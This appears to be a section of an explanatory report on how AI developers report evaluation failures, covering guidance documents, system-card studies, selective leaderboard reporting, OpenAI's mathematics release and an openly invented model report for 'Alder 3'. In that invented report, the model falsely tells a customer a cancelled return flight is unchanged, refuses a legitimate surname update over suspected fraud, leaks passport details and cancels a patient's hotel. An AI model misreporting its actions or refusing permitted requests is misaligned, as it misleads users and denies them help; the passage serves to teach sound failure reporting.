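| Guidance | Kinds of failure | Severity | Repeat runs and uncertainty | Runs left out | Examples |
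|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | Sort failures systematically | Worst-case figures can suit risk assessments | Several runs per item, with intervals | Keep a record of discarded settings | Keep full logs |
| ISED | – | – | Intervals for almost all evaluations | – | Invented examples if real ones are unsafe |
| Amironesei and Dunietz | Known failure modes, in some cases | Risk analyses, in some cases | Optional | – | – |
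| McCaslin and colleagues | – | – | Number of runs and a measure of uncertainty | – | One item with a response |

None of the four recommends that developers publish a count of failures by kind and severity. NAAIMES comes closest, but its advice on sorting failures is meant to help evaluators find faults in their tests. It recommends that evaluators keep the logs but does not call for publishing them.

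In NIST's general template, the only required field identifies the model. Evaluation results are optional, so a developer could follow the template without publishing any. A more detailed version recommends including results. It also recommends listing technical limitations, such as known failure modes, if the developer knows that people are likely to try unsuitable uses. A developer that never looked for such failures would have nothing to list.

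There is a better reason why STREAM doesn't require reports to describe the kinds of errors a model makes. When a model fails a test of weapons knowledge, the result is reassuring, and the main worry is that a poor test caused the failure. The criteria therefore cover which safeguards were active and how hard the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance. A hospital choosing a model worries about the failures themselves, so it needs to know what they were.

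NIST is also working on guidance for running and reporting tests. It published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results as well as averages, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

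In the comment, the group that developed the twelve measures of agent reliability asks NIST to add the variation between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. The group also recommends that claims include whether a person will check the model's work, since 90% accuracy may be good enough for an assistant but too low for a system that acts alone.

### What developers publish

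Developers describe their tests in system cards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. These cards were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two analysts rated the reporting independently, then settled their disagreements with the third author. The companies also had a chance to object.

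At least one card met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, but the reporting of any single test was much less complete. The Claude card met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly for its best-reported test, and the Gemini card met 5 of 19 for its best-reported test. The o3 card met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

To learn about errors from a card, a reader needs the number of failures, their kinds and severity, the number of repeat runs, the runs left out, and some examples. None of the three cards included an example question from these tests. On a virology test that appeared in all three, only Google's card gave labelled confidence intervals, but unlike the other two it gave no human scores for comparison. The study didn't assess kinds of error, severity or excluded runs because STREAM has no criteria for them.

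The lack of examples matters most for private tests. Anthropic's card reported results on 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the model failed because it lacked a fact or because it couldn't plan. With only 33 questions, the score could also have a standard error of up to 8.7 points. Reed and colleagues note that one example, with dangerous details removed, would reveal little of the test.

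The virology test also shows why a card should explain its scoring rule. OpenAI asked its models to pick a single answer to each question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's card could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

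These cards are more than 18 months old and the comparison covers only chemical and biological tests, so it is a poor guide to the cards of late 2026. More recently, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation Cards*) built a system that collects published results from many sources. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

The records for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a setting used to run the model. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, the developers' records contained none of these details and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them.

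Readers can seldom check one source against another, because only one party reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

The figures may overstate how often details are missing, because a developer could have described its settings in a document that isn't in the database. Disagreements between organisations may also come from different settings rather than mistakes. In either case, a reader still can't tell why two published scores differ.

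Reuel and colleagues also trace each score to a specific section of a benchmark and a scoring rule. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH refers to its accuracy on the advanced mathematics section of MATH-500. Their system rates how complete and comparable the reports are, but not whether they describe the kinds or severity of errors.

### Selective reporting

A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. McCaslin and colleagues give several examples. Developers have tested many versions of a model and tuned them to particular benchmarks, or compared a new model's scores with a competitor's outdated ones. Some have published safety results only for a model with its safeguards on, which could make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

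*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a website that rates models using votes from people who compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even when the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions of a model have the same true rating, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest measured rating will be, on average, about 20 points above the true rating. If a company publishes only that rating, readers will overestimate the model, even though the measurement is real.

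Users benefit when a company releases its best version. The company can remove the selection bias in that version's score by testing it again with new votes or new items, and it should publish how many versions it tried. NAAIMES similarly advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and use a separate set, typically 20% to 30% of the total, for the final score.

This makes the final score less precise. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 1.3 points with 500 items but 2.7 points with 125. The larger standard error is still better than a hidden bias, because readers can see it and allow for it.

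NAAIMES also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments, along with a draft of the report, before they get access to the model. This prevents them from quietly dropping a test because the model did badly on it.

Critics of AI can report selectively too. Someone who tries 1,000 prompts and posts the five silliest answers shows that the model can fail in those ways, but a reader may think such failures are common. Critics should also say how many prompts they tried and how they chose the examples.

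### 722 manuscripts from 4,000 problems

OpenAI's release of mathematics papers in October 2026 shows how much the meaning of a result depends on how many problems the model tried. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

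The release's 722 manuscripts cover 372 problems, some with only partial results, so a reader who sees only the manuscript count could overestimate how many problems the model solved. The model tried 4,000 problems and made at least some progress on 9.3% of them (372 / 4,000). That is an impressive rate for research problems, and more attempts per problem might raise it. But if a mathematician gives the model one similar problem, it will most likely make no progress.

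The other 3,600 or so problems matter as much to a user as the 372. Suppose one model returns 372 correct proofs and marks the rest as unsolved, while another returns 4,000 confident proofs, of which 372 are correct. Users of the second model have to find the correct proofs among about ten times as many false ones. A report on such a release should therefore give separate counts of the failed attempts that the model marked as unsolved and those that ended in a false proof.

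The three withdrawals should also be reported as a share of all the manuscripts, which is 0.4%. That figure includes only the errors that someone noticed within a day. Experts could produce a better estimate by checking a random sample of the manuscripts that have no computer-checkable proof. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) puts the share with such a proof at about 45%, which leaves roughly 400 to sample from.

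### A model report for an invented system

The report below describes Alder 3, an invented model that answers questions about contracts, reads charts, writes spreadsheet formulas and changes travel bookings. All the numbers are also invented, but they are consistent with each other, so readers can check the calculations.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Alder 3 fails about 4.5% of our customers' requests in these four tasks (95% interval 3.2% to 5.8%), before any allowance for grading errors |
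| Conditions | Version 3.0, high reasoning setting, safeguards on, English only, no person checking the work |
| Choice of items | 1,200 requests, drawn at random from those of October 2026 with customers' permission, 300 per task. Nobody ran the model on them before the draw |
| Audit of items | Two reviewers who couldn't see the model's results rejected 20 requests, five per task, because the request was ambiguous or the answer key was wrong |
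| Runs attempted | 6,040 |
| Runs excluded | 100 on the rejected requests, and 40 that ended in software faults, all of which we repeated successfully |
| Runs scored | 5,900, or five on each of 1,180 requests |

The claim names the conditions because a different setting or group of customers could change the result. The next table gives the failures by type and task, with 95% margins that treat the five runs of a request as one cluster:

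| Task | Runs | Wrong answer | Abstained | Refused | Cut off | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1,475 | 40 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 59 (4.0% ± 2.0) |
| Charts | 1,475 | 130 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 148 (10.0% ± 3.1) |
| Spreadsheets | 1,475 | 33 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 44 (3.0% ± 1.6) |
| Bookings | 1,475 | 58 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 74 (5.0% ± 2.2) |
| Total | 5,900 | 261 | 37 | 13 | 14 | 325 (5.5% ± 1.1) |

The total failure rate is 5.5%, but the claimed rate is 4.5% because it weights the four tasks by their share of real requests. Contracts make up 60% of those requests, spreadsheets 20%, and charts and bookings 10% each. A customer who mostly needs charts should expect a failure rate closer to 10%.

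Two people independently labelled the cause of each of the 261 wrong answers and agreed well (κ = 0.78). After they settled their disagreements, 112 answers came from misreading an image, 58 left out something the customer had asked for, 37 contained a wrong fact, 29 had a calculation error and 25 broke a booking rule.

**Persistence.** The model passed all five runs on 1,075 of the 1,180 requests (91.1%). It failed all five on 36 requests and had mixed results on 69. Those 36 requests account for 180 of the 325 failed runs, so more than half of the failures came from requests where trying again did not help.

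**Severity.** The raters assumed that the customer would act on the answer without checking it. They rated 190 wrong answers as minor, 66 as major and five as critical. All five critical errors concerned bookings and came from three of the 295 booking requests. This is 1.0% of those requests, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.9%. The three cases were:

- A customer asked to move an outbound flight and keep the return. In three of five runs, the model cancelled the return, which the airline could not restore, and told the customer that it was unchanged.
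- In one run, the model sent a traveller's passport details to another customer with the same surname.
- In one run, it cancelled a hotel room for a patient who was travelling to hospital the next day.

**Confidence.** The model stated its confidence in each of the 5,836 answers it completed:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 5,000 | 110 | 2.2% |
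| 80% to 94% | 636 | 71 | 11.2% |
| Below 80% | 200 | 80 | 40.0% |

A customer who checked only the 836 answers with confidence below 95% would find 151 of the 261 errors (58%). But the model's stated confidence was at least 95% for all five critical errors, so customers should check every booking change, whatever the stated confidence.

**Changed inputs.** The evaluators reworded 400 of the requests, 100 per task, and ran each new version five times. Failures rose from 112 to 148 out of 2,000 runs, an increase of 1.8 ± 1.5 percentage points. They also replaced 100 digital charts with photographs of printed copies. Failures rose from 52 to 95 out of 500 runs, an increase of 8.6 ± 5.4 points. They did not test other languages.

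**Random examples.** A random-number generator picked three of the 325 failed runs, and the report prints all three whether or not they are interesting:

- Asked how much notice a tenant must give, the model answered 30 days. The contract says 60 days after the first year. (Major)
- Asked for the 2023 sales in a bar chart, it gave the figure for 2024. (Minor)
- Asked to update a passenger's surname after a wedding, it refused because it suspected identity fraud. (Refusal)

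**Grading.** An AI grader scored the runs, and people then checked every failure and 200 randomly chosen passes. Two of those passes should have been failures (1.0%, interval 0.3% to 3.6%). At 1.0%, the grader would have missed about 56 failures among the 5,575 passes, which would raise the total failure rate from 5.5% to 6.5%. At 3.6%, the total failure rate would be 8.9%. Grading therefore adds more uncertainty here than the number of requests does, and the evaluators could reduce it by checking more passes.

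**Data.** The company publishes a table of all 6,040 attempts, listing the request number, task, outcome, severity and stated confidence for each. It keeps the requests private to protect its customers, but an outside auditor has read them and signed a statement about the answer keys.

**Corrections.** The report has its own version number, separate from the model's. The more detailed version of NIST's template requires one for this purpose, since a developer may need to correct a report while the model stays the same. Anyone can dispute a result by quoting its request number, and the company promises to reply within 30 days. It keeps the old versions online and lists each change with the numbers before and after:

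| Report version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First publication | – |
| 1.1 | A reader showed that a chart's labels were illegible, so the company removed that request, which the model had failed in all five runs | Chart failures fall from 148 in 1,475 runs (10.0%) to 143 in 1,470 (9.7%) |
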